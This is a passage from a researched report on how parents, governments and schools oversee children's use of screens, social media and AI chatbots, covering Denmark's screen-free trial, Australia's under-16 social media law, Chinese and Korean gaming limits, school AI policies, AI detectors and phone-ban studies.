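The clearest randomised trial of cutting screen use at home comes from Denmark. In *Screen Media Use and Mental Health of Children and Adolescents*, Schmidt-Persson, Rasmussen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 89 families with 181 children either to carry on as usual or to give up nearly all leisure screen use for two weeks. In the second group, all the children and at least one adult swapped their smartphones and tablets for basic phones lent by the researchers for calls and texts. They could still watch television or use a computer for up to three hours a week, and had half an hour a day for necessities such as schoolwork.

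The researchers checked compliance with tracking software and television monitors, and 83 of the 86 children in the screen-free group stayed under seven hours of screen time a week.

Parents filled in a standard questionnaire about their children's emotions, behaviour and friendships at the beginning and end of the study. On its 40-point scale of difficulties, the children who gave up screens improved by 1.67 points more than the others (margin of error 0.67 to 2.68). This was a moderate gain of about half a standard deviation, mostly from fewer emotional problems and problems with other children. Parents also reported that these children became more considerate and helpful.

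The parents knew which group they were in, and those who had just spent two weeks without phones may have wanted to see an improvement. Of 408 eligible families, 92 agreed to take part, so the participants were unusually keen to cut down. The children averaged about nine years old, and most had few difficulties to begin with. It is not known whether the gains lasted.

The Danish study's main limitation as a guide to parental controls is that whole families took part. The adults gave up their phones too, and the children may have benefited mainly from their parents' attention. A parent who blocks a child's apps but keeps using their own phone is doing something quite different. Ordinary limits are also much milder than a near-total ban, so their effect on mood, if any, is probably smaller than in that study.

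Trials of parental control software remain very rare. Przybylski and Nash called for randomised trials of home filters in both of their papers. Stanford's *Youth Well-being Project* now includes experiments with about 1,000 parents and their children aged 9 to 14, in partnership with Qustodio, which makes parental control software and so has a commercial interest in the results. The researchers are comparing limits that parents impose with limits that families work out together, and plan to measure mental health, social life and schoolwork. If the experiments work as designed, they should help to answer a question that surveys have not settled in more than a decade.

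### Conflict, lost trust and hiding

Eight of the studies that Stoilova and colleagues reviewed reported harm, mostly based on interviews and app reviews. Parents and children described more arguments, less trust and a loss of privacy. Some of the harm affected children who weren't in trouble. Teenagers aged 14 to 18 and their parents complained that tools blocked innocent pages, and a Russian survey found that children with parental controls knew less about the internet and online safety. Przybylski and Nash point out that over-blocking particularly affects gay, bisexual and transgender teenagers, who rely heavily on the internet for information about health and relationships.

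The same doubt applies when surveys link parental controls to bad outcomes. A Latvian study that followed children for a year found that those with parental controls were more likely to develop compulsive internet use, and its researchers blamed overly strict parenting. Given the Dutch results, the parents may equally well have installed the controls because they saw the habit forming.

However, restriction could plausibly cause harm by provoking what psychologists call "reactance", the urge to recover a freedom that someone has taken away. *Beyond Restriction*, a 2025 survey of Chinese adolescents, found that those with stricter parents were more involved in cyberbullying, both as bullies and as victims, and used reactance to explain the link. The link was stronger where parent and child felt alienated from each other, particularly for boys. This is another survey taken at one point in time,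 but the pattern fits the idea that restriction is more likely to backfire in homes where the relationship is already poor.

A teenager who resents a control can argue, find a way round it, or stop telling her parents things. The last is the most worrying, because so much family oversight depends on children speaking up. The five-step chain works about 22% of the time when a child tells an adult one time in three and the other steps rarely fail. If a strict control made one of those other steps perfectly reliable but reduced telling to one time in four, the chain would work about 18% of the time, though the parents would probably feel safer.

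### When controls seem to help

Controls and rules are most likely to help younger children. Their parents already use controls more, and children tend to accept rules more readily before they want to decide for themselves. Geurts and colleagues suggest that rules may work mainly if they are set before the habit forms. The pupils in their study were already 10 to 16, and Dutch children often get a first smartphone at around nine. Research on alcohol found that strict rules protected adolescents mostly when they hadn't yet started drinking. It is a reasonable guess that the same is true of phones, which would favour setting limits on the day a child gets a device.

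Agreement between parents and children also seems to matter, though the evidence is thinner. In interviews with the families of ten children aged 2 to 6 in South Korea and the United States, settings worked better when parents and children had chosen them together. In reviews of parental control apps, children were more positive about those that left them some control or improved their relationship with their parents. Researchers designed better tools when they worked with families. None of these studies was a trial, and families who can agree on settings probably have fewer problems anyway. But agreeing on settings takes only a conversation, and some evidence supports having that conversation in any case.

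In Project MYST, the teenagers who managed their use least well had been through more hardship, and some had a problem drinker close to them. When that person is a parent, careful supervision, jointly agreed settings and calm talks about the internet are unlikely. This suggests that controls that depend on parents will tend to be weakest for the children who need protection most.

### What carries over to chatbots

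The findings about parents should carry over to chatbots best, because the same parents are involved. Many will act after trouble has started, and some will drop their rules and intervene on the spot instead. Time limits should also work on a chatbot roughly as they do elsewhere. If the girl's father sets quiet hours, she will probably use ChatGPT less at night, which may help her sleep.

Time spent is a much poorer guide to danger with a chatbot than with television, games or social media. A teenager who spends three hours getting help with chemistry is in less danger than one who spends five minutes asking how to hide weight loss. Studies of those older media often treat fewer hours as a success in itself, which makes little sense for a tool that children use mainly for schoolwork.

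The discouraging results for home filters apply less well to chatbots. A filter typically blocks a page based on its address or certain words. A chatbot writes each reply anew, so there is no page to put on a blocklist, and the company's software can read the whole conversation before answering. It could in principle do far better than a filter, for example by refusing to help a girl skip meals while still explaining what too little food does to her body. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT sometimes did this. How well these protections work depends on the company and can't be predicted from the record of broadband filters.

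Co-use and conversation have the best record against online risks, but they are harder to apply to a chatbot. A parent can watch a video with a child and talk about it, but sitting in on a private chat changes what the child types. Friends also see some of what happens on social media and may tell an adult, whereas nobody else sees a chat with an AI. Parents can still ask their children what they use chatbots for and try one together on a school project, but this won't show them the questions their children ask late at night.

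Monitoring probably also does more damage to trust. Teenagers tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, so reading the transcripts is closer to reading a diary than to checking which websites a child has visited. OpenAI's decision not to show parents the transcripts therefore looks sensible. Meta gives parents a list of topics instead. In October 2026 it began extending its supervision tools to its separate Meta AI app, where parents can monitor and restrict what their teenagers do, according to MediaPost's *Meta Expands Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026). No study has compared how much teenagers hide under each arrangement.

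The older research hardly covers safety notifications, since filters and timers don't tell a parent that a child may be suicidal. A notification can alert a parent who had no idea anything was wrong, but the parent decides what to do next. The Dutch study suggests that a frightened parent may first take the phone away, and in that study stepping in more often didn't help the underlying problem. If the girl's father took her phone, he would end her conversations with ChatGPT about food, and the warnings would stop too because she could no longer use the account. She would still be hungry and might be less willing to talk to him about it.

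## What happened when governments set the limits instead of parents?

A legal limit applies to every family, so it doesn't depend on parents switching on controls, the step where parental controls most often fail. Australia, Britain, China and South Korea have all tried such limits. None has clearly produced the large change its government wanted, mostly because companies enforced the limits loosely and children easily got round them. But there are signs from Australia that a weakly enforced law can still change what families consider normal.

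### Australia's minimum age for social media

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required certain social media companies to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The regulator, eSafety, named ten platforms it thought the law covered: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. The law doesn't cover online games or messaging services such as WhatsApp. Parents can't give a child under 16 permission to hold an account, and neither they nor their children face any penalty. According to eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the regulator told platforms that asking users their age was not enough. The law covers only accounts, so a 14-year-old can still watch YouTube without signing in.

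The companies removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, and blocked another 310,000 by early March, according to The Star's *‘A minute to get around it’* (2026). But the share of children aged 10 to 15 with a recently used account fell only from 52.4% to 42.1%. Australia has roughly two million children of those ages, so about 200,000 fewer of them had a recently used account. Many of the 4.7 million accounts were presumably dormant or duplicates, and some children opened new ones.

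Use fell even less than account ownership. Courtney Barnes and colleagues surveyed 408 adolescents before the law and again three months later, and BMJ Group summarised their results in June 2026. *Why Bans Fail* (2026), a brief from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, describes a survey of 507 teenagers aged 14 to 18 by economists and psychologists. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports on a commercial survey that the research company Pureprofile published six months after the law began.

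| Source | Children | Time since the law began | Share still using restricted platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety | 803 aged 10 to 15 | 3 to 4 months | 81.5% in the past four weeks (85.9% before the law) |
| BMJ Group | Under-16s in a sample of 408 | 3 months | Over 85% |
| BFI | 14- and 15-year-olds in a sample of 507 | 3 to 4 months | 63.8% in the past week |
| AdNews | Under-16s | 6 months | 78% |

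In all four surveys, most under-16s were still on the platforms. The lowest and highest figures are more than 20 points apart, probably because the researchers recruited quite different groups of teenagers. Barnes's sample, for example, came mostly from New South Wales.

Barnes and colleagues also provide a rough natural experiment, because the law covered only some of their participants. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among the older teenagers. If the younger group would otherwise have followed the older one, the law cut daily use by about 18 points. But if the sample split evenly into its three age groups, each nine-point change represents about a dozen teenagers. Daily use among 12- and 13-year-olds did not change.

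### Why the accounts survived

Half of the children who still had an account (50.2%) told eSafety that the platform had never asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said it had guessed their age wrongly. Another 37.1% had falsely listed their age as 16 or over, while fewer had got help from a parent or used a VPN, which disguises a user's location. Most children had little reason to look for a workaround. In the Pureprofile survey, only 31% had ever gone through a face scan, and nearly half of those had passed as over 16.

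The regulator, eSafety, blames the companies. Its *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* lists poor practices at Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Some platforms let children repeat the same age check until they got the result they wanted. Some invited children who had already given an age under 16 to take a check.

Enforcement has been slow. eSafety has to prove in court that a platform failed to take reasonable steps, which means examining what the platform could have done and at what cost. Children's presence on the platform isn't enough to prove this. In June 2026 the government announced that it would double the original maximum fine of A$49.5 million (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026), and by October eSafety's guidance listed A$109.2 million (EconoTimes, *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted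 Accounts*, 2026). That month the communications minister expected eSafety to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube (Stanciuc, *Social media ban*, 2026).

The law is also under challenge in Australia's High Court, which in early November heard two cases arguing that it restricts political communication, one from Reddit and one from a rights group (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*). The government defended the law in court as a "modest" step (The Express Tribune, 2026, *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step*).

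### Wellbeing, and what parents know

Nobody has yet shown that the law changed children's wellbeing. Most children in the eSafety survey reported little or no change in their wellbeing, offline activities or signs of compulsive use, and 65.4% thought the law had not affected them. Most of them were still on social media, so these results are weak evidence of what would happen if children left. eSafety plans to follow the same families until late 2027 and compare children who lost their accounts with those who kept them. That comparison will be hard to interpret, because the children who stay off are likely to differ from the rest in other ways.

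Some activity moved elsewhere. Children used messaging services and online games more often, and the share using Pinterest, which eSafety did not count as restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%.

The most worrying result is that the share of parents who did not know that their child had used social media in the past four weeks rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. The rise appeared only among parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds. Children may have started hiding their use, or parents may have assumed that the law had dealt with it, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the state's limit seems to have left most of the children on the platforms while weakening some families' oversight, since parents who think their child is off a platform have no reason to ask what happens there.

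### Britain's age checks

Britain restricted what children can see but let them keep their accounts. Since July 2025, the Online Safety Act has required services to use strong age checks to keep under-18s away from pornography and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

The best evidence on how families treat these checks comes from *Are children safer online?* (2026), for which the charity Internet Matters surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents. Euronews (2026) reported that 46% of the children thought age checks were easy to get past, while 17% called them difficult. One mother caught her 12-year-old son drawing on a moustache with an eyebrow pencil, and the software estimated his age as 15.

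About half of the children said that a platform had recently asked them to verify their age, and 32% admitted getting round a check, according to Newswav's *Some children are drawing on fake moustaches to bypass online age checks*. The most common method was entering a false date of birth. AVPA, the trade body for age-check companies, notes in its *Response to Internet Matters report* that 13% of children had done this, and argues that it isn't a failure of age-checking technology. That is technically fair, since a service that accepts any birth date has hardly checked anything. But the distinction doesn't help parents much, and AVPA's members sell the stronger checks.

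One parent in six had helped a child get past an age check. A newsletter from BrightCanary, which sells monitoring software to parents, reports that 26% had allowed it (Paredes (2026), in *Instagram Instants, Age Verification Doesn't Work, and More 3-Year-Olds Have iPads*). The larger number probably includes parents who allowed it without helping. Some of these parents may have known the app well and judged it harmless. But the law was supposed to spare parents the decision, and at least one in six still made it by getting a child past the check, without the settings or notices that come with a linked account.

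In the same survey, 49% of children had come across harm online in the past month. Without a matching figure from before the checks began, it is unclear whether the checks reduced children's exposure to harm.

### Gaming limits in China and South Korea

China has gone further than any other large country in restricting minors' gaming. In 2019 it limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays, with none between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In 2021 it cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., and only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Players have to register with their real identity, and games companies have to block minors outside the permitted hours.

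David Zendle and colleagues tested China's 2019 playtime rules in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (2023), using records of more than seven billion hours of play. In a given week, an account was 1.14 times as likely to be used for heavy play after the rules took effect as before. The researchers had decided in advance to treat only a change of about twofold as meaningful, so they counted this as no real change. A check on the 2021 rules gave a similar result.

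These records are far better than survey answers, but they did not identify which players were children. If a fifth of the heavy players were minors and the rules had stopped all of them, heavy play would have fallen by 20%, well short of a twofold change. The study is therefore strong evidence against a large fall in gaming across the population, but much weaker evidence about the children the rules were for. Still, heavy play rose slightly, which one would not expect if the limits had worked very well. A child playing on a grandparent's account would also not be recorded as a minor.

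South Korea set a narrower limit, requiring online game companies from November 2011 to lock out under-16s between midnight and 6 a.m. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use, Internet Addiction, and Sleeping Hours in Korean Adolescents* (Jiyun Choi and colleagues, 2018) concluded that the law's effect on internet use was too small to matter in practice. The law mainly covered computer games, and many teenagers moved to games on their phones. The government ended the lockout in January 2022 and kept a separate system that lets families choose playing hours.

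### Evasion, norms and the pressure on parents

These results suggest that state limits fail because children evade them. The University of Chicago brief suggests why evasion might grow. It estimates compliance among 14- and 15-year-olds at about 27%, but the teenagers surveyed said, on average, that around three-quarters of their peers would have to stay off before they would do so themselves.

If 27 of 100 teenagers stay off social media, the few who need only a handful of companions are content. The others find that most of their friends are still online, and some go back, which leaves less company for those still off. The researchers calculated that compliance would hold steady only at about 18%. The revised version of *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that compliance had dropped to about 5% two months later. Teenagers also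 saw those who complied as less popular, so the most influential teenagers had probably stayed online.

Stated thresholds are people's guesses about their own behaviour, and the 27% is based partly on a comparison with 16- to 18-year-olds, who would probably use these platforms more anyway. But the later drop is the kind the model predicted, and it was steeper.

The same reasoning supplies the best argument for a common rule. A family that keeps its daughter off Snapchat cuts her off from her friends, but she would lose much less if every family did the same. Many parents might prefer that outcome but be unable to reach it one household at a time, which economists call a collective-action problem. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who worked on the Australian study, writes of goods that people pay for but would wish out of existence if they could (*Norms Can Be More Powerful Than Law*). A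 law can in principle get every family to act at once.

There was some movement of this kind in Australia:

| Statement | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children: most kids my age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children: kids without social media are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents: accounts are common in my child's peer group | 73.4% | 60.0% |
| Parents: I feel pressure to conform to what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |

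About one parent in 19 stopped feeling the pressure, a modest gain. eSafety reported these answers only for children under 16 and their parents, so they don't show how attitudes would have changed without the law. Some people may also have given the answer that the government's advertising encouraged.

However, children's beliefs about their peers moved by 11 points, while their use of the platforms fell by only about four. In the tipping-point model, beliefs about what others are doing drive behaviour, so use could fall further. For that to happen, the belief that most children use social media would have to become a minority view, which is still a long way off. The fall in pressure was clearest among parents of 10- to 12-year-olds, many of whose children had yet to start using social media. This fits the Dutch research on household rules, which suggests that limits work best before the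 habit forms.

Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, says the law aims for long-term cultural change rather than immediate results, MLex (2026) reported. The government compares it to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison makes the law sound easier to enforce than it is, because a shopkeeper can see the customer, while a child can use a phone in any bedroom. Public health researcher Amrit Kaur Purba seems to take the fairest position, arguing in an editorial on the Barnes study that low compliance makes it hard to judge what the policy could achieve. Australia has tested a lightly enforced age limit, and nobody has yet tested a strictly enforced one.

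Teaching children that rules of this kind are a formality also does harm. Nansen, Sandberg and colleagues (2026), in *From Phreaking to Sneaking*, held focus groups with 15 Australians aged 12 to 16, who mostly saw the ban as unfair and ineffective and had learned from the checks where the gaps were. Fifteen participants are too few to show how common this is. Renee Jones, whose son Noah was at first a plaintiff in one of the court cases, has a different objection. She fears what social media does to young people but thinks the ban leaves them ignorant of how to handle it.

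None of this has reduced public support. *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16* (Anderson, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 9,750 people published in July, found that nearly six in ten American adults back a ban for under-16s, with more support than opposition in every major demographic and partisan group. Fortune (2026) reported that 62% of parents in Britain favour such a ban, though many doubt it would work. Support among Australian parents was 68.6% before the law and 68.1% three months in, when many of them could already see its gaps. Parents may value having a rule to back them up even when their own child ignores it.

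### Legal limits on chatbots

Australia's minimum age for social media does not cover AI chatbots. eSafety found no statistically significant change in children's chatbot use, according to *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026). But most of the children still had social media, so they had little reason to switch to chatbots.

Australia regulates chatbots through separate industry codes, part of what *Social media minimum age restrictions* (Gascoyne, Sivell and Grassi, 2026) calls the "phase 2 industry codes". eSafety registered codes covering AI companions in September 2025, and they took effect in March 2026. Companion services that can produce sexual or self-harm material have to check users' ages and keep that material from children. A 15-year-old can still use a chatbot, but the service has to limit the topics it covers.

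California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the user is talking to an AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take steps against sexual content. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage things such as self-harm. He feared it would amount to a ban on minors using these products. The same month, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors outright and require age verification.

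In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that combine a state limit with parental control. Companies would need a guardian's consent before offering a minor emotional companionship, and would have to let guardians set time limits and receive risk alerts. If a company was unsure of a user's age, it would have to apply the settings for minors.

No published study yet shows whether any of these rules keeps children away from harmful conversations. The social media record suggests watching how the rules use the words "know" and "reasonable", because a duty that depends on knowing a user's age gives a company little reason to find out. It also suggests watching what children type when a service asks for their birth date, since half of Australia's remaining account holders had been asked nothing further.

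The tipping-point argument applies less well to chatbots. Teenagers stay on Snapchat largely because their friends are there, but a chatbot is just as useful to a girl whose friends have all given it up. Peer pressure should therefore do less to undermine a limit on companion chatbots, and applying the same rule to everyone should do less to sustain it. Homework is a partial exception, since a pupil who obeys a ban competes for marks with others who don't. The American girl who asks late at night how to get through a day on very little food isn't trying to keep up with anybody. If a law blocked her from using one chatbot, she could try another without her friends noticing.

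## How do schools oversee AI use, and do school technology rules work?

Unlike parents, a school can set one rule for hundreds of children, and unlike governments, it has adults in the room to enforce it. American schools have used these advantages to get phones out of lessons. Most leave decisions about AI use to individual teachers, however, and their rules rarely reach homework. AI rules may also have only modest effects, since strict phone rules that pupils largely obeyed have barely changed test scores.

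### What a school's AI rules contain

American public schools usually get their acceptable-use policy from the district, the local body that runs a group of schools. *In the US, Caution Rules on AI Ahead of K-12 School Year* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) covers several of the largest districts, whose AI rules mostly concern which tools pupils may use and who has to give permission.

Chicago's list of approved educational software includes some AI products but not ChatGPT or Claude. Houston lets pupils under 14 use approved tools only for classroom assignments and under staff supervision, while older pupils need a parent's consent and a teacher's permission. Los Angeles screens tools for privacy and requires parental consent for certain apps. In September 2025 the Los Angeles Times reported that the district also barred under-13s from using AI in class and made older pupils sign a responsible-use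 policy, but those rules don't seem to appear on the district's website.

Other rules cover how pupils use AI on assignments. Orange County, Florida, lets pupils research with AI but forbids them to hand in graded work that AI produced, and asks teachers to decide what else is allowed. New York City drafted a traffic-light scheme that sorted uses of AI into green, yellow and red. A few districts ban AI for younger children. Katy, outside Houston, barred generative AI tools, which produce text or images on request, up to sixth grade.

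The 15-year-old with the garden-centre job would therefore face different rules depending on where she lived. In Chicago, ChatGPT would not be on the approved list. In Houston, she could use an education version of ChatGPT that the district provides, if her parents and her teacher agreed. In Miami, the district would offer her Google's Gemini. In August 2025 Miami's school board asked for AI guidance for teachers, but a year later the district had apparently published none.

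### How many schools have rules

Written policies are spreading, but more slowly than AI use. In the 2023–24 school year, 18% of American principals told RAND, a research organisation, that their school or district had given any guidance on AI. By spring 2025, 45% of principals said their school or district had an AI policy, according to eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?*, which reports RAND's later surveys. By then, 54% of pupils and 53% of core-subject teachers were using AI for school.

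Some people seem not to know the AI rules their schools have. Only 34% of teachers in the 2025 surveys reported a policy on AI and cheating, and more than 80% of pupils said their teachers had not explicitly taught them how to use AI for schoolwork. Other surveys give higher figures, but they conflict. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 73% of children had heard such rules, while Mills Rodrigo cites a Common Sense Media figure of 44% for teenagers who had received guidance on when to use AI in coursework. The wording of the questions probably explains part of the gap, since a pupil who has heard "don't let it write your essay" may not count that as guidance.

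Britten (2026), in *Study*, read the published policies of 122 districts and schools in 38 states and rated each on a five-point scale from permissive to prohibitive.

| Level | What pupils may do | Share of the 122 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use AI openly, with lessons about it and tools for everyone | 3.3% |
| 2 | Use AI within a published framework of approved uses | 27.9% |
| 3 | Use AI when the teacher explicitly allows it | 44.3% |
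| 4 | Use only vetted tools or get permission, with a heavy emphasis on penalties | 17.2% |
| 5 | Nothing: the school treats AI use as misconduct | 7.4% |

About a quarter of the 122 district policies restrict or ban AI, which the article's summary rounds up to "nearly 30%". Britten describes the policies as a structured sample, not a picture of every district. The coding relied on public documents, so it probably includes few districts without written policies. The regional comparisons deserve more caution than the totals. Texas averages 5.0, a complete ban, but that average may rest on a handful of districts because the 122 policies are spread over 38 states.

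State guidance has had limited influence on local policy. Although 63% of the districts and schools were in states with official AI guidance, only 15.6% referred to it in their own documents.

### The teacher decides

In the largest group in Britten's table, the district sets an outer limit and each teacher sets the rule within it. A pupil with six teachers can therefore have six AI policies, and her access to AI depends partly on whether each teacher likes it.

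Many of those teachers have had little help. *Teachers Say Lack of AI Guidance Is a Major Problem* (Langreo, 2026) reports on a Gallup and Walton Family Foundation survey of 2,069 teachers in February and March 2026, in which 48% had received only informal guidance on using AI in their own work and 34% had received none. For grading and feedback, 58% had no guidance. The survey covered teachers' own use of AI, not how they police their pupils' use. Still, teachers with no guidance on using AI for marking are poorly placed to decide whether pupils may use it for essays.

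Some of the delay comes from each level of government waiting for the one above. An assistant principal in Streator, Illinois, told Langreo that leaders there were waiting for the state board, and perhaps for federal guidance, before writing a full policy. Waiting is understandable in a small district, which could otherwise have to write the policy twice. Meanwhile, Ray Yanek, who teaches English at the town's high school, said some colleagues hold back from trying AI because they don't know what is acceptable. At least seven states now legally require districts to have a policy, and Britten found that districts write policies more reliably when the law requires them than when they are only advised to.

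In 2023–24, 13% of principals in the highest-poverty schools reported guidance on AI, compared with 25% in the lowest-poverty schools. RAND later projected from districts' own plans that nearly all low-poverty districts would have trained teachers on AI by autumn 2025, compared with about six in ten high-poverty districts (Education Week, 2025).

Most of the rules also focus on pupils and so miss risks created by staff. Nearly two-thirds of the documents Britten coded address mainly pupils, and just one organisation has a policy aimed mainly at staff. Yet in most of the districts Britten has worked with this year, adults created the bigger risks. Staff had uploaded copyrighted curriculum to personal chatbot accounts and shared special-needs evaluations without removing pupils' details, which rules about essays do not prevent.

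The largest gap in school oversight is AI use at home. Mills Rodrigo found that districts largely don't address it, and Britten notes that a ban on school networks does little to stop a pupil with a smartphone. The gap is partly appropriate, because schools have limited authority over children's evenings. But it leaves parents to oversee homework, the main thing children use AI for, and they often don't know which rule the teacher set.

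Parents want schools to do more both to restrict AI use and to teach it. In a September 2026 poll of 1,528 parents, reported in the National Parents Union's *Where Parents Stand on AI in Schools* (2026), 71% supported banning pupils from using AI chatbots during the school day and 77% wanted schools to teach children to use AI effectively, so at least 48% held both views. The organisation campaigns against outright bans and presents its results accordingly, but the two wishes are compatible if a trained teacher supervises the lessons. Of the parents polled, 79% wanted every teacher trained.

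### Filters, monitoring software and AI detectors

Schools also use software to enforce their rules, and they have far better evidence about phone bans than about any of these programs.

Web filters block sites on the school's network or devices. A 2023 Florida law requires districts to limit pupils to age-appropriate material and to keep social media off the internet access they provide, unless a teacher directs otherwise, according to *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (Figlio and Özek, 2025). A school can enforce a filter better than a parent can because it often owns both the network and the laptop. But pupils can get around a school filter, like a home filter, by using another device, and a district that buys its own chatbot has to leave that chatbot unblocked.

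Monitoring software scans what pupils write in their school accounts and alerts an adult to signs of self-harm, violence or bullying. Education Week (2025) described a report in which 43% of pupils sought relationship advice from AI and 42% sought mental-health support, often through tools their school provides. If the girl typed her questions about food into one of those tools, the school might be the only institution able to see them, and monitoring software could help her in a way that a cheating rule can't.

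Monitoring software that rarely flags a pupil by mistake can still produce mostly false alarms, because real danger is rare. Suppose that in a school of 1,000 pupils, ten write something in a given month that shows real danger, and the software catches eight of them. Suppose it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 990, perhaps for a class essay on *Romeo and Juliet* or a bad joke. That makes about 20 false alarms, so roughly seven in ten alerts would be mistaken. Staff who open 20 false alerts a month may start to skim them all.

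Much depends on what happens after the alert. Schools have an advantage over most parents because they may employ a counsellor who knows how to talk to a child in distress. But schools are closed at night and for most of August. If an alert arrives on Friday evening and nobody acts on it until Monday, detection has worked but the response has failed. False alarms can also do harm, since a child may be taken out of class to explain a private message to an adult she hardly knows. A pupil who learns that the school reads her account can use her phone instead.

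The same arithmetic applies to AI-writing detectors, which estimate from patterns in the wording whether a machine wrote a text, but the consequences for innocent pupils are worse. If 100 of 500 essays are AI-written against the rules, a detector that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of honest work would flag 88 essays. Eight of those would be honest, so about one accusation in 11 would be false. If only ten of the 500 essays broke the rules, the same detector would flag eight of them and about ten honest ones, so more than half the accusations would be false. A teacher therefore has less reason to trust the detector when most pupils follow the rules.

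A detector also can't distinguish permitted help from forbidden help. If a school lets pupils gather ideas with AI but not write paragraphs with it, a pupil who copies phrasing from her AI notes into her own draft may look the same to the detector as one who had AI write the whole essay. eSchool News reports that half of pupils in RAND's 2025 surveys worried about being falsely accused of using AI to cheat. A teacher can treat a flag as a reason to ask a pupil how she wrote the essay, but using it as proof would be unfair.

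### What school phone bans have achieved

Phone bans are the best-studied case of a school limiting a technology that pupils want to use.

*School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing* (Goodyear, Randhawa and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 in England, at 20 schools that barred recreational phone use and ten that allowed it. The study, known as SMART Schools, collected data at one point in time, so it can't show what changed when a school brought in its rule.

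Figlio and Özek studied Florida's school phone ban, the first statewide one, in one of the ten largest US school districts. The ban covered every school in the district, so they compared schools where pupils had used phones heavily before it with schools where pupils had used them less, expecting any effect to be larger in the heavy-use schools. This method probably understates the effect, because the ban also applied to the comparison schools.

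Two national studies examined lockable phone pouches. Pupils seal their phones in the pouches on arrival, carry them all day, and unlock them at a magnetic base when they leave. Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, used records from Yondr, the leading pouch maker, and compared changes in schools that adopted pouches with changes in similar schools that had not. They published their analysis plan in advance. Burland, Carminucci and colleagues (2026), in *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth*, made a similar comparison using the individual test results of 3.3 million pupils at 4,600 schools.

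| Study | Phone use | Marks | Discipline | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodyear and colleagues | About 40 minutes a day less at school, no clear difference overall | No clear difference | No clear difference in classroom disruption | No clear difference |
| Figlio and Özek | Used only to sort schools | Up 0.6 percentile points | Suspensions up 12% in the first year | Not measured |
| Allcott and colleagues | Pupils using phones in class down from 61% to 13%, by teachers' estimates | Close to zero | Suspensions up about 16% in the first year, then back to normal | Down in the first year, up later |
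| Burland and colleagues | Phones in use on site down about 20% | Up about 0.01 standard deviations a year | Not among the main findings | Not among the main findings |

#### Phone use

Strict bans reduce phone use at school, but estimates of the drop vary because each measure has its own flaw. Teachers' estimates depend on what they notice and perhaps on what they hope. Location signals understate the drop among pupils because they also come from the phones of staff and visitors, and can come from phones sitting unused in pouches. Allcott and colleagues found that these signals fell by about 30% by the third year, which they treat as a lower bound.

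In the English study, pupils in restrictive schools spent about 40 minutes less on their phones during the school day, but their use over a whole weekday was not clearly different. They may have made up the time at home, where the school's rules don't apply. In a 2025 survey of more than 1,500 American teenagers, 40% said their school's policy led them to use their phone more outside school (Schwamm, Ho and colleagues, 2025, *Fairness and Focus*).

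#### Marks

The gains are very small. *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains* (Barshay, 2026) gives the Burland estimate as 0.0087 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out pupils' scores are), or about a third of a percentile point for a pupil in the middle of the range. Allcott and colleagues could rule out average gains larger than about 0.008, so the two national studies agree more closely than the headlines about them suggest. Allcott and colleagues found modest gains in high schools (about 0.024) and small losses in middle schools.

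Tom Kane, the Harvard economist who led the Burland study, defends the small gain by arguing that it seems to continue after the first year, so it could add up, and that pouches cost about $25 per pupil, while tutoring costs thousands. If a gain of 0.0087 standard deviations recurred every year from sixth to twelfth grade, it would total about 0.06, or a little over two percentile points. That would be worth $25. But few schools have had pouches long enough to test whether the gain recurs, and the price leaves out the staff time needed for enforcement. Spending more on pouches also wouldn't increase the gain, so they can't replace tutoring.

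The older European studies of school phone bans found mixed results. According to Allcott and colleagues' summary, bans in England raised test scores, especially for low achievers, and Norwegian bans improved girls' grades, but similar Swedish bans had no academic effect. The English bans dated from 2012 or earlier, when phones offered pupils much less to do. All three studies relied on school leaders' recollections of when their bans began.

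Teachers and school leaders rate the bans much more highly. *Do Student Cellphone Bans Improve Academic Achievement?* (Klein, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of 596 American educators said phone restrictions had improved learning, behaviour, mental health and engagement. They may be crediting the bans with calmer classrooms, a benefit that maths tests don't measure.

#### Discipline

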